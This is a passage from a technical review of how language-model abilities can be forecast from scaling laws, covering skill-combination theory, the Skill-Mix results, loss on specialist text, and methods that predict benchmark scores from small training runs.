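The argument extends to combinations of skills by grouping the passages at random into bundles of two. A bundle counts as failed if the model fails either passage, so a model that fails 2.5% of passages fails at most 5% of bundles. Each bundle uses 2k random skills, which can be treated as k random pairs. The graph linking skill pairs to bundles therefore has the same k and θ as the graph linking single skills to passages had when the model failed 5% of passages, so the same inequality gives the same guarantee for skill pairs.

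For a model that fails 5% of passages, with k = 8, the guarantees are:

| Share of skills or combinations covered | Competence at single skills | At pairs | At fours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 84% | 69% | 44% |
| 90% | 75% | 55% | 20% |
| 95% | 62% | 32% | none |
| 99% | none | none | none |

When the failures halve, the guarantees that held for single skills now hold for pairs, and those that held for pairs now hold for sets of four. Arora and Goyal assume that the reducible loss halves when parameters and data both grow tenfold, as the Chinchilla formula implies. Competence at pairs then reaches the earlier level for single skills after one such step, competence at sets of four after two, and competence at sets of eight after three. Each step takes a hundred times the compute, so getting from single skills to sets of four takes ten thousand times as much. The guarantees are lower bounds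 on competence, so real models may improve faster.

The theory's most striking conclusion is about combinations of skills that the model has never seen. Suppose there are 10,000 skills and a model is good at single skills after training on 10^10 tokens. A larger model trained on 10^13 tokens should then be about as good at most combinations of eight skills. There are more than 10^27 such combinations, so the training text can have contained only a tiny fraction of them. If the theory is right, we should expect models to combine skills in new ways, because this follows from the falling loss and the random mixing of skills in text. The theory measures only success on text that needs all the skills, and does not define what it means to combine them.

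### Skill-Mix

In *Skill-Mix* (2023), Yu, Kaur and colleagues, including Arora and Goyal, tested whether chatbots can combine skills on request. They collected 101 language skills that have a Wikipedia entry or listing, such as metaphor and red herring, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing. The test draws k skills and a topic at random and asks for a short text, of at most k − 1 sentences, that illustrates every skill. In one example, GPT-4 had to write about duelling using self-serving bias, metaphor, statistical syllogism and everyday physics. It compared the certainty of victory to that of an object falling to the ground, and blamed any possible defeat on uneven terrain. It used four sentences instead of the permitted three, but corrected this when asked to check its answer. The researchers took over seven minutes on average to answer a question with four skills.

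An answer earns a point for each skill, and one each for keeping to the topic, making sense and respecting the length limit. The researchers drew 100 combinations for each k, collected three answers to each from every model and kept the best result, with GPT-4 as the grader. The table gives the share of combinations with full marks:

| Model | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 | k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
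| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 5% | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | 22% | 5% | 2% | – | – |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 28% | 2% | 0% | – | – |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 53% | 20% | 8% | 4% | – |
| GPT-4 | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |

Much of GPT-4's decline comes from the all-or-nothing scoring. At k = 6, it earned 84% of the points for skills. If it got each skill right independently with that probability, it would get all six right 35% of the time. In a stricter version, Yu and colleagues removed the 17 most common skills and gave no credit for a skill that the text mentioned by name. GPT-4's score then fell to 12% at k = 5 and 8% at k = 6.

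Scores also depend on the grader. LLaMA-2-70B gave LLaMA-2-7B full marks on 33% of triples, while GPT-4 gave it full marks on none. Human graders might not resolve this, because when five researchers tried grading, their grades differed from one another by more than their average differed from GPT-4's.

Yu and colleagues think the LLaMA-2 family supports the theory, because its larger models could generally handle more skills. But three models are weak evidence, and at k = 3 the 13-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher than the 70-billion-parameter model. Scores also depended on more than pretraining. Xwin-LM-70B, which another team built on the LLaMA-2 base models, got full marks on 22% of triples, compared with 2% for LLaMA-2-70B-Chat. The theorem is also about understanding text from the training distribution, while Skill-Mix tests whether a model can write text on request.

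The better evidence comes from combinations of skills that are unlikely to appear in training text. Yu and colleagues estimated that a public training corpus of about 5 × 10^10 sentences would contain at most 7% of the possible combinations of a topic with five of their less common skills, and 0.1% of those with six. In the harsher version of the test, GPT-4 succeeded 12% of the time with five skills and 8% with six, so some of its correct answers must have combined skills in ways absent from that corpus. But the estimate assumes that skills occur independently, which the researchers checked only for pairs. OpenAI also had not disclosed GPT-4's training text, which may have been larger than that corpus.

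Later work has used Skill-Mix to train small models. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned LLaMA-2-13B-Chat on texts written by GPT-4. Training on texts that each showed one skill raised the model's success at single literary and rhetorical skills from 52% to 87%, but its success at pairs went from 17% to 15%. Adding texts that combined two or three of these skills raised success at pairs to 51%. The model also got better at combining skills from other categories, such as logic and common sense, which the training texts had shown only one at a time. Its score on triples of those skills rose from 4% to 37%. Mistral-7B improved from 8% to 49% on the same triples, and from 1% to 13% on combinations of five, although no training text had combined more than three. The results held up when Claude 3 Opus replaced GPT-4 as the grader.

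Zhao, Kaur and colleagues think these gains fall outside the theory, which assumes that a model can combine no more skills than its training passages do. They suggest that the models learned a "meta-skill" of combining skills. This is a problem for forecasters, because training on about 14,000 short texts gave two small models an ability that their pretraining loss did not indicate.

In *Skill Neologisms* (2026), which used GPT-5 as the grader, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had low accuracy on two of the ten publicly released skills, both forms of logical argument. None of these later scores comes from a frontier model, and the GPT-4 figures date from 2023, so neither is a guide to what the best models can do now.

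### Random links, prerequisites and thresholds

The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that passages draw their skills at random. If the 10,000 skills instead belonged to 20 separate fields of 500, and each passage took all its skills from one field, a model could fail every passage in one field, which is 5% of all passages, and have no competence at 500 skills. If passages drew their skills at random, the same number of failures could leave the model with no competence at no more than about 64 skills.

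Arora and Goyal defend the assumption with Winograd's sentence. Passages that require pronoun resolution describe many kinds of situations, so they also require many other skills. This argument is plausible for pronouns, which occur everywhere, but less so for specialist skills. A passage that requires organic chemistry usually requires other chemistry too, and rarely requires unrelated knowledge such as the rules of cricket.

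Other graph models keep the randomness but change how learning works. In *A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners* (2024), a learner acquires skills directly from texts. When texts need few skills, it learns them easily but has trouble linking them. When texts need about five, single skills are harder to learn, but past a threshold the learner acquires both the skills and the links between them. Complex text can therefore slow learning at first, whereas in Arora and Goyal's theory it always helps, because they take the loss as given. The 2024 paper's formulas assume that skills are learned independently, and they differ from its simulations when texts contain few skills.

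Nayak and Varshney (2024), in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, object that Arora and Goyal's theory assumes the Chinchilla scaling rule instead of explaining it and has no sudden transition. In their own model, a network first learns concepts from texts. It can learn a concept from a text if it has already learned every other concept in that text, much as a reader can guess one unfamiliar word in a sentence but not three. Skills come in levels. To acquire a skill, the network needs one of the concepts associated with it and all of its prerequisites on the level below.

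Two skills on the same level become linked once they have occurred together often enough in the training text. Nayak and Varshney then assume that the ability to combine skills is transitive: a model that can combine A with B, and B with C, can also combine A with C. It can therefore combine any skills that a chain of links connects. If each skill has c links on average, the share γ of skills in the largest connected group satisfies

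γ = 1 − e^(−cγ)

For c below 1, the only solution is zero, and the skills form many small islands. Above 1, a single group, the giant component, soon takes in most of them. A task that needs m skills from this level has an expected accuracy of at least γ^m:

| Average links per skill | Share of skills in the giant component | Guaranteed accuracy on a task needing four skills |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0% | 0% |
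| 1.1 | 18% | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 12% |
| 2 | 80% | 40% |
| 3 | 94% | 78% |

Prerequisites make higher-level skills connect later. A link between two skills counts only if all the prerequisites of both are in the giant component of the level below. If each skill has three prerequisites and that component contains 80% of the lower level, only 0.8^6, or 26%, of the possible links count. Advanced skills would then need almost four times as many co-occurrences before they began to connect.

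This could explain plateaus. If a task needs skills from only one level, accuracy jumps when that level connects, but it rises smoothly if the skills are spread around a single middle level. In one of Nayak and Varshney's examples, the skills cluster around levels 20, 60 and 95 out of 100, and accuracy rises in three stages with plateaus between them. They conclude that a plateau may mean another jump is coming.

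This theory isn't much use for forecasting yet. The researchers chose the levels, prerequisites and clusters to illustrate the idea and did not measure them in text. On a benchmark, a plateau before the next jump would look the same as a permanent ceiling. Transitivity is also a strong assumption. Nor can we use the order in which real models learn skills to choose between the two theories. Liu and colleagues found that combined tasks usually emerge after their parts, but this fits both theories, because combinations also lag behind single skills in Arora and Goyal's.

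### The skills that the guarantee leaves out

Even if all its assumptions hold, the theorem allows some skills to lag behind and does not identify which ones. If there are 10,000 equally common skills and 10% can be exceptions, any 1,000 of them could lag, so we can't use the theorem to predict whether a particular skill will.

The exception can include many more skills when some are more common than others. The general version of the theorem weights each skill by how often text requires it, so a 10% exception covers a tenth of all skill uses. If the frequencies of 10,000 skills followed the quantization model's power law with a parameter exponent of 0.35, the 200 most common skills would make up about 90% of uses. The other 9,800 could all lag without breaking the guarantee. The theory implies that models tend to become competent at common skills sooner, but this does little to predict when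 they will learn a rare one.

Arora and Goyal divide text into clusters, such as everyday writing, finance and science, and their theorem applies within each cluster if the loss there is known. But they also recognise that the overall loss is a weighted average over clusters, and that the theory can't predict how fast the loss falls in any one of them. A model's reducible loss could halve overall while hardly changing on chemistry, and the theorem would then not imply any improvement in chemistry. They ask what the scaling laws for mathematics or code look like, which would have to be measured.

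## Loss on specialist text as a measure of specialist ability

The overall loss averages over many kinds of text, so forecasters can instead measure the loss on the kind they care about. To estimate how much virology a planned model will know, they could measure small models' loss on virology papers that weren't in the training data, extrapolate that loss to the planned model, and treat the predicted loss as a measure of its ability in virology. They could do the same with computer code or mathematics.

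Loss on specialist text is an appealing measure because a rare skill helps on a much larger share of the tokens in its own field. In the earlier example, learning to multiply lowered the overall loss by only 2.3 millionths of a nat, but in a collection of arithmetic exercises where one token in twenty depends on that skill, it would lower the loss by 0.115 nats, which is easy to measure.

A full forecast takes three steps:

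1. Train small models on the planned mixture of data and measure their loss on the specialist text.
2. Fit a scaling law to those losses and extrapolate it to the planned run.
3. Work out from existing models how scores in the field change with this loss, and read off the expected score.

Schaeffer and colleagues' method for forecasting scores is similar, except that it uses the correct answers to a benchmark instead of specialist text.

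### Choosing and scoring the text

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, developed a reproducible procedure for measuring specialist loss. They describe this loss as a measure of compression. A program can use a language model to compress text by encoding each token in −log₂ q bits, where q is the probability the model gives that token, so a model with a lower loss produces a smaller file.

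They chose text to match each field they wanted to test:

| Field | Text | Characters | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | Web pages | 131 million | Five, including TriviaQA and MMLU |
| Programming | Code from GitHub, mainly Python | 98 million | HumanEval, MBPP, DS-1000 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics preprints | 101 million | Four, including GSM8K and MATH |

If a model has already seen a text in training, its loss on that text will be misleadingly low. Most developers don't publish their training data, so Huang and colleagues used the newest text they could get, from June to October 2023. But researchers now write some of their papers with the help of language models, and such prose may be easy for a model to predict, whatever the subject, because it resembles the model's own output.

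Huang and colleagues used bits per character to compare models that split text differently. This measure works like the bits per byte in the comparison of Chinchilla with Jurassic-1. Suppose one model splits a passage of 1,000 characters into 250 tokens and has a loss of 2.0 nats per token, while another splits it into 200 tokens and has a loss of 2.4. The first model has the lower loss per token, but its total loss is 500 nats and the second model's is 480. Dividing each total by the number of characters and by ln 2 gives 0.72 and 0.69 bits per character, so the second model is slightly better.

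Huang and colleagues also gave every model the same amount of preceding text, 1,900 tokens, because a longer context makes prediction easier. They tested only base models, which have had no post-training, reasoning that a model tuned to answer questions no longer predicts arbitrary text well. The procedure doesn't need much text. On web pages, the correlation with benchmark scores stopped improving at about 3 million characters, or roughly 75 papers of 40,000 characters each.

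### Tasks that improve only below a threshold

Before relying on specialist loss, one would want to know whether models with equal loss have equal abilities. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* tested this in 2024, using the loss on a whole training corpus. The researchers trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese, for up to 3 trillion tokens, and tested copies saved during training on 12 tasks. When they plotted scores against loss, all three models fell on a single curve for each task, so a small model trained for a long time did about as well as a large model trained briefly to the same loss.

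On eight tasks, including trivia questions and reading comprehension, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four tasks were an exam in English, an exam in Chinese, and a set of school mathematics problems given in both languages. On these, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb.

A threshold in loss implies a threshold in model size. For a fixed amount of data, the loss of a model with N parameters is L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where L∞ is the floor it approaches as the network grows. The loss falls below a threshold η when

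N > N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

With an exponent of 0.34, if the gap between the threshold and the floor is 10% smaller than a forecaster thinks, the model has to be about 36% larger to reach the threshold.

But finding η requires models whose loss has already fallen below it. The researchers also trained 28 smaller models, with up to 6 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens, and all of them stayed close to chance on the four harder tasks. A forecaster with only those 28 models could have extrapolated their losses but could not have known that scores would start to rise once loss fell below 2.2. The threshold also depends on the tokeniser and the training corpus, so it doesn't carry over to models that use different ones.

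### Compression and benchmark scores

Huang and colleagues compared 31 public models, including some specialised in code or mathematics. In each of the three fields, the correlation between bits per character and the average benchmark score was about −0.95. When they averaged over all fields, a straight line predicted a model's score from its bits per character with a root-mean-square error of 3.1 percentage points. The models came from different companies and differed in architecture, tokeniser and training data, so this is stronger evidence than a curve fitted to versions of one model. However, the models are from the Llama 2 generation, and the benchmarks are easy by current standards.

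The correlation was much weaker when the text did not match the ability being tested, as when the researchers compared mathematics scores with the loss on web pages, or knowledge scores with the loss on code. Even a small mismatch slightly weakened it. For MMLU, whose questions come largely from exams and textbooks, the correlation was −0.93 with the loss on textbooks and −0.89 with the loss on web pages.

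Alibaba's Qwen models scored better in mathematics than their loss implied, and Huang and colleagues left them out of the mathematics fit because they found signs that the training data had included benchmark questions. DeepSeek's coding models also consistently scored better than their loss implied, perhaps because they were trained on private data similar to the tests. A developer can thus raise a score by training on a small amount of well-chosen material that hardly affects the loss on the field's ordinary text.

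The straight line may also result from the researchers' choice of models. They deliberately excluded weak models whose abilities had not yet emerged, so the line cannot show where an ability begins. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) questions whether a relationship that holds for prose also holds for code, which earlier work treated as a kind of natural language even though it has strict syntax and formally defined abstractions.

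Huang and colleagues picked their texts by hand and left open how to find the best text for a given test. Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024) offer a method in *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*. They measured the loss of 90 public models on text from tens of thousands of websites. For each site, they compared every pair of models to see whether the one with the better benchmark score also ranked higher at predicting that site's text. A site scored higher when this held for more pairs and when the models in those pairs ranked further apart.

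With so many sites and only 90 models, some sites would score well by luck. Thrush and colleagues got stronger evidence by training new models on text selected in this way. At 160 million parameters, these models did better on all eight benchmarks than models trained on text chosen by an established automatic method, and roughly matched models trained on text chosen by the best hand-designed filter. In later preregistered experiments, the advantage over other methods grew with model size, up to 1.4 billion parameters. A forecaster could use the same calculation to find the texts whose loss best tracks scores on a virology exam, provided that existing models already differ in their scores.

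### Predicting one loss from another

A developer who already has a scaling law for general web text may not need a separate one for every field. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, found that a simple formula relates a model's loss on one kind of text to its loss on another:

L_y = K × (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

Here L_x might be the loss on web pages and L_y the loss on code. E_x and E_y are the values the two losses would approach with unlimited parameters and unlimited data from the same training corpus. K and κ are fitted constants. The researchers trained 528 models with 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters on six datasets, ranging from web pages to pure code. Their curves also predicted results well for six larger models trained with 20 times the compute.

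The exponent κ determines whether improvements on one text help less or more with another as the model gets better. For models trained on web pages and tested on code, κ was above 1, so the benefit shrank. If κ were 2, for example, reducing L_x − E_x from 0.8 to 0.7 would lower the loss on code by 0.15K, but reducing it from 0.2 to 0.1 would lower it by only 0.03K. On benchmark questions, κ was often below 1, so each further improvement in general loss lowered the loss on the correct answers by more than the last. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suspect that the relevant material is rare in the training corpus, so models learn it late, which would fit the quantization model.

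E_y matters even more for a forecast about a specialist field. It is often well above the loss a model could reach by training directly on the specialist text. If a developer removes most virology from the training data, the loss on virology papers may level off at a high value no matter how far the general loss falls. A forecast based on a curve from an unfiltered corpus would then overestimate the model's knowledge of virology.

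In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 6,000 saved copies of models, changing one factor at a time, to find which design choices shift these curves. The training data made a large difference, and even removing duplicates from one corpus shifted the curve slightly. The tokeniser and architecture made little difference, although the architectures included Mamba, which works differently from a transformer. Model size, context length and optimiser settings hardly mattered.

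As in the experiments of Wei and colleagues, the loss on correct answers could improve even when the score did not. A Mamba model never did better than guessing on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, but its loss there followed the formula as closely as it did on other tasks.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) state in *Small-Scale Experiments* that each training corpus has its own curve relating loss to capability, so changing the data breaks the link between the two. Within one corpus, a model's loss determines its position on the curve, and the scaling law determines the resources needed to reach that position. They take this mainly from Mayilvahanan and colleagues, and illustrate it with models of 4 million to 268 million parameters on six multiple-choice tasks. Models with similar loss had similar scores, even when the researchers randomly chose the number of layers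 and other architectural features.

The illustration has limits. Such small models probably do little better than guess on the harder tasks, such as MMLU, and models that guess will have similar scores whatever their loss. The shape of the curve also varied greatly between tasks, and sometimes a lower loss went with a lower score. Lourie and colleagues therefore use loss to choose between model designs trained on the same data, which doesn't require knowing the curve. Forecasting does require knowing it, including the part that no model has reached, and developers usually change the training data from one generation of models to the next.

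Huang and colleagues probably found a single line for models with very different training data because they measured loss on text from the field itself. Adding mathematics to a corpus improves both a model's mathematics scores and its loss on mathematics papers, so the model moves along the line. Its loss on general web pages might hardly change, so if loss were measured on those pages, the model would seem to jump to a new curve. Measuring loss on specialist text should therefore make forecasts less sensitive to the training data, though the Qwen and DeepSeek results show that it doesn't eliminate this sensitivity.

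### Equal loss, unequal performance

Even when trained on the same data, two models with the same loss can differ in how well they learn other tasks. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained models to fill in missing words in artificial text, for which they could calculate the lowest possible loss. They then tested how well the models could learn other tasks, by training them further or by training a simple classifier on their internal features.

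After the loss had almost reached its minimum, further training kept improving performance on the other tasks. Larger models also did better than smaller ones with almost the same loss. Adding a training objective designed to make a model worse at other tasks could do so without changing its loss. Two models can give the same probabilities and still represent the text differently internally, and some representations are more useful for new tasks. Models performed better when small changes to their parameters changed the loss little, a property called flatness.

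This disproves the general claim that equal loss means equal ability, but it may matter little for large language models. The differences were clearest near the lowest achievable loss, and Liu and colleagues say that models of real text are hard to train that far. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* responds with the same point, and adds that it tested models by prompting them, without further training on the task.

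A chemistry study is harder to dismiss on these grounds. In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Sagawa and Kojima (2026) trained models with up to 204 million parameters on molecules written as strings of symbols for atoms and bonds, then tested them on 36 tasks of predicting a molecule's properties. The loss fell steadily with larger models, more data and longer training. It also fell on the molecules in the tests, which is the equivalent of a falling specialist loss.

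Larger models usually predicted the properties better too. To test the effect of longer training, Sagawa and Kojima compared 17 copies of a 4.9-million-parameter model, saved over four passes through the data. Scores after further training on each task soon levelled off as pretraining continued. When the researchers trained only a simple classifier on the model's internal features, lower loss went with worse results on 26 of the 36 tasks. Performance peaked before the end of the first pass, so repeated data doesn't explain the decline. Flatness, which had predicted performance in the work of Liu and colleagues, did not reliably predict it here either.

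These models were small, and a string of atoms gives only a compound's structure, while a chemistry paper may also discuss whether the compound is toxic. A model can get very good at predicting missing atoms without learning anything about toxicity. The results are weak evidence about language models trained on chemistry papers, but they show that loss on text from the right field can keep falling while the ability being measured doesn't improve.

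### Knowing a field and working in it

Virology papers contain much besides virology, such as author names, references, statistical formulas and stock academic phrases. Suppose 1% of the tokens report findings that only an expert could anticipate, and a model raises the probability it assigns to each of them from 0.1 to 0.5. Its average loss falls by 0.016 nats. If references make up 15% of the text, another model could achieve the same fall by improving its predictions there by 0.11 nats per token. Judged by average loss, both models would seem to have made equal progress in virology. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026), a philosophical paper, similarly argues that compression always reflects sensitivity to some structure but does not establish what the compressor understands.

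*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether some tokens are more informative than others. The study ranked 18 reasoning models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, on six difficult benchmarks in science, mathematics, programming and general knowledge. Loss on web text predicted the ranking poorly, with an average rank correlation of 0.36. An existing method that measures loss on worked solutions, giving more weight to tokens to which a stronger model assigns high probability, did no better, at 0.33.

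Patel and colleagues then calculated 80 measures on the last 1,000 tokens of each solution, such as how often a model's first guess was right on rare words. A combination of these measures, fitted to four benchmarks, ranked the models on the other two with an average correlation of 0.81. The best single measure chosen in the same way reached 0.54. Comparing the combination with plain loss is somewhat unfair, because only the combination was fitted to known scores. Post-training had also changed these models, so Huang and colleagues would have excluded them. But the result suggests that averaging over all the tokens discards much of the useful information in a text.

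Loss on specialist text cannot measure knowledge that nobody wrote down, whichever tokens it is computed on. An experienced technician may see at a glance that a cell culture is unhealthy, or know how a failing procedure usually goes wrong, and never mention it in a paper. Published methods sections also describe the version of a procedure that worked, often without the failed attempts before it. A model could predict these sections very well and still be little help to someone whose experiment has failed.

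The loss also doesn't test whether a model can carry a plan through. When researchers measure it, the model predicts each token from the human author's preceding text, so its own mistakes never affect what comes next. In a real task, its mistakes affect later steps, and small error rates compound as they do in exact-match scoring. If a task takes 100 correct decisions and errors are independent, a model that gets each one right with probability 0.99 finishes the task 37% of the time, and one with probability 0.999 finishes it 90% of the time. If one token in a hundred in a text is such a decision, and the two models predict the other tokens equally well, their average losses differ by only 0.00009 nats per token. A model that can notice and correct its errors might do much better than this calculation implies, but the loss on a finished text doesn't measure that skill either.

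The evidence that loss on specialist text measures specialist ability comes almost entirely from short tests. Every benchmark question Huang and colleagues used fitted into 2,048 tokens, including the examples in the prompt, and Patel and colleagues did not test agent tasks. A low loss on virology papers is therefore fair evidence that a model can answer questions about virology, but much weaker evidence that it could run a research project. Loss on laboratory notebooks or records of debugging sessions, with the mistakes left in, would probably be a better test of practical skill than loss on published papers. However, such records are harder to collect, and the model would still be predicting somebody else's next step.

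## Forecasting benchmark scores from small training runs

To predict a model's score on one test, forecasters can measure small models' loss on the test's correct answers, extrapolate that loss to the planned model, and estimate the score from it. This requires no specialist text, and it works quite well for some tests but badly for others. Researchers disagree about whether using the loss helps at all, or whether fitting the score directly against compute is better.

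### From compute to loss to accuracy

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, worked out the two-step method in detail. They give a model each question followed by its correct answer and record the loss on the answer, in bits per byte. For each test, they then fit two formulas:

1. L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E
2. Accuracy = a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

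The first equation is the Chinchilla formula with new constants. The second is a sigmoid, because very weak models guess and very strong ones get nearly everything right. L₀ is the loss at which the curve is steepest, k determines how steep it is, and a and b together set the upper and lower limits of accuracy.

They fitted both formulas to a "ladder" of 16 small models. The models had four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and each size was trained separately on 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. The targets were two OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion. Training the ladder took 5.2 × 10^21 FLOP, just under 1% of the compute used for the two targets together. The larger target took about 200 times as much compute as the largest ladder run.

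The table gives the error of each forecast as a percentage of the true accuracy. The noise column shows how much the loss varied over the last ten saved copies of the largest ladder model.

| Test | Subject | Noise in the loss | Error, 7 billion | Error, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | Everyday physical tasks | 0.19% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| MMLU | Exams in 57 subjects | 0.26% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
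| HellaSwag | Sensible endings to short scenes | 0.09% | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| Social IQa | Social situations | 0.23% | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | Common sense | 0.56% | 4.2% | 4.7% |
| ARC-Easy | Easier school science | 0.66% | 9.4% | 11.4% |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 0.34% | 10.6% | 7.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science | 0.40% | 16.9% | 17.5% |

On the first four tests, the forecasts were within 2 percentage points of the true score. Over all eight, the average error was about 4 points. The noisier tests had larger errors, so a forecaster can partly tell in advance which forecasts to distrust. Bhagia and colleagues had already left out two other tests for being too noisy.

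An error in the first step, predicting the loss, can grow in the second, which converts that loss to accuracy. On ARC-Challenge, the predicted loss was 7% too high for the smaller target model and 9% too high for the larger one, so the predicted accuracy was too low. If a sigmoid rises from 25% to 100% and k has a magnitude of 8, an error of 0.05 in the loss near the midpoint shifts the predicted accuracy by about 7 points.

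Developers often train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because small models are cheaper to run. In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) tested whether forecasts still work under such over-training. They trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three collections of text. Over-training shifted the curve of reducible loss against compute but left its exponent about the same. They predicted the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters and 900 billion training tokens to within 0.7%, using runs that took a three-hundredth of the compute.

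To predict scores, they related the average error rate on 17 tests to the loss on general web text, using six small models. They then forecast the results of a 6.9-billion-parameter model that took about 20 times as much compute as the six together. The table shows how far each predicted error rate was from the true one, as a percentage of the true rate:

| Training text | Average of 17 tests | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy | OpenBookQA |
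|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.14% | 80% | 29% | 17% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 26% | 5% | 8% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.9% | 82% | 26% | 2% |

The forecasts of the average score were very accurate, probably because overestimates on some tests cancelled underestimates on others. But an average score, like an average loss, doesn't show which skills a model has. The accuracy also depended on the largest of the six models, which had 1.4 billion parameters. When Gadre and colleagues left it out, the error for RedPajama rose from 0.05% to 10.6%.

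### The probability of wrong answers

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced much of the difficulty of predicting multiple-choice scores to the wrong options. The loss on the correct answer depends only on the probability a model gives that answer, but the score also depends on whether any wrong option has a higher probability.

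Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and four models of increasing size give these probabilities to the options. The remaining probability goes to other text.

| Model | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Perth | Loss on "Canberra" (nats) | Canberra's share among the options | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 3.91 | 20% | 0 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 22% | 0 |
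| C | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 1.20 | 33% | 0 |
| D | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 59% | 1 |

From model A to model C, the probability of the right answer, Canberra, rises fifteenfold and its loss falls by 2.7 nats, but the score stays the same because every model gives Sydney a higher probability. A model that gave Canberra 0.10 and Sydney 0.08 would have the same loss as model B but get the question right.

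Schaeffer and colleagues measured this effect in five families of models on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between training compute and the models' scores. On ARC-Challenge, when the score was the log probability of the right answer, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. When they divided the right answer's probability by the total for all the options, as in the share column above, only about 40% of questions had a correlation that high. Converting the shares into right and wrong answers weakened the correlation further. Using the Brier score instead did not restore it, even though that score is continuous.

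These fluctuations don't cancel out over many questions. Moving probability from Perth to Melbourne may not change the answer, but moving the same amount from Perth to Sydney may. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a separate scaling law for every wrong option of every question. The probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together, which gives some hope for this approach. But among questions where the right answer had the same probability, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether such laws would extrapolate.

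Adding the wrong answers to the loss is not enough to improve a forecast. When Bhagia and colleagues tried this, the error in their MMLU forecast for the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 1.3% to 18.3%.

Michaud gives another explanation, which follows from the quantization model. Accuracy may stay flat because the network has not yet learned the mechanism that the question requires. Models A to C may have learned only that the answer is an Australian city, which makes both Canberra and Sydney more probable. Knowing which city is the capital would be a separate skill that these models may not have learned yet.

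If the wrong answers are the main problem, a more detailed model of small networks' probabilities should improve the forecast, but it may not help if the mechanism is missing. The share column could help tell these two cases apart. A share that climbs slowly before the score changes, as it does between B and C, suggests partial knowledge, while a share that stays flat and then jumps would fit Michaud's reading better.

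### How often the fits work

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed the data of Gadre and colleagues, using all 46 tests instead of the selected 17. Scores closely followed a simple law, linear after a transformation of the loss, on only 18 tests (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse as the loss fell, changed direction, were very noisy, showed no trend or rose suddenly.

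The 39% measures how well the curves fitted, not how well they predicted larger models, although people often cite it as the share of downstream laws that extrapolate reliably. A curve can fit well and still extrapolate badly. On the other hand, the tests with a sudden rise count as failures here, even though a sigmoid, which Bhagia and colleagues use in their two-step method, described them better. The models were also small, so some of the tests without a trend may have been too hard for them.

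Seemingly harmless changes also altered the fits, including changes to the text used to measure loss. Models trained on C4 and on RedPajama followed the same curve on HellaSwag when loss was measured on web pages, but the C4 models seemed clearly better when it was measured on computer code. On CoQA, a test of conversational questions about a passage, switching from web pages to code reversed which training set seemed better.

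Lourie and colleagues also compared these results with another project that had used some of the same training data and tests. The two projects differed in details such as architecture, prompts and the number of answer options. Three of the ten tests they shared showed clearly different trends:

- On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in one project but followed a clean scaling law in the other.
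- On MMLU, scores improved in both, but the shape of the curve and the amount of noise differed greatly.
- On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one project found a trend and the other did not, because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

A forecaster therefore can't apply a published curve to a new model, even for a familiar test. Lourie and colleagues (2026) add that scaling laws for scores have the same tuning difficulties as those for loss, and that these difficulties compound over several stages of training and many tests.

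### Fitting accuracy directly

At Apple, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, replied that the loss is an unnecessary detour. They hold the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed, at 20 in the main experiments, and relate accuracy Q to training compute C with a single formula:

−ln Q = A/C^α

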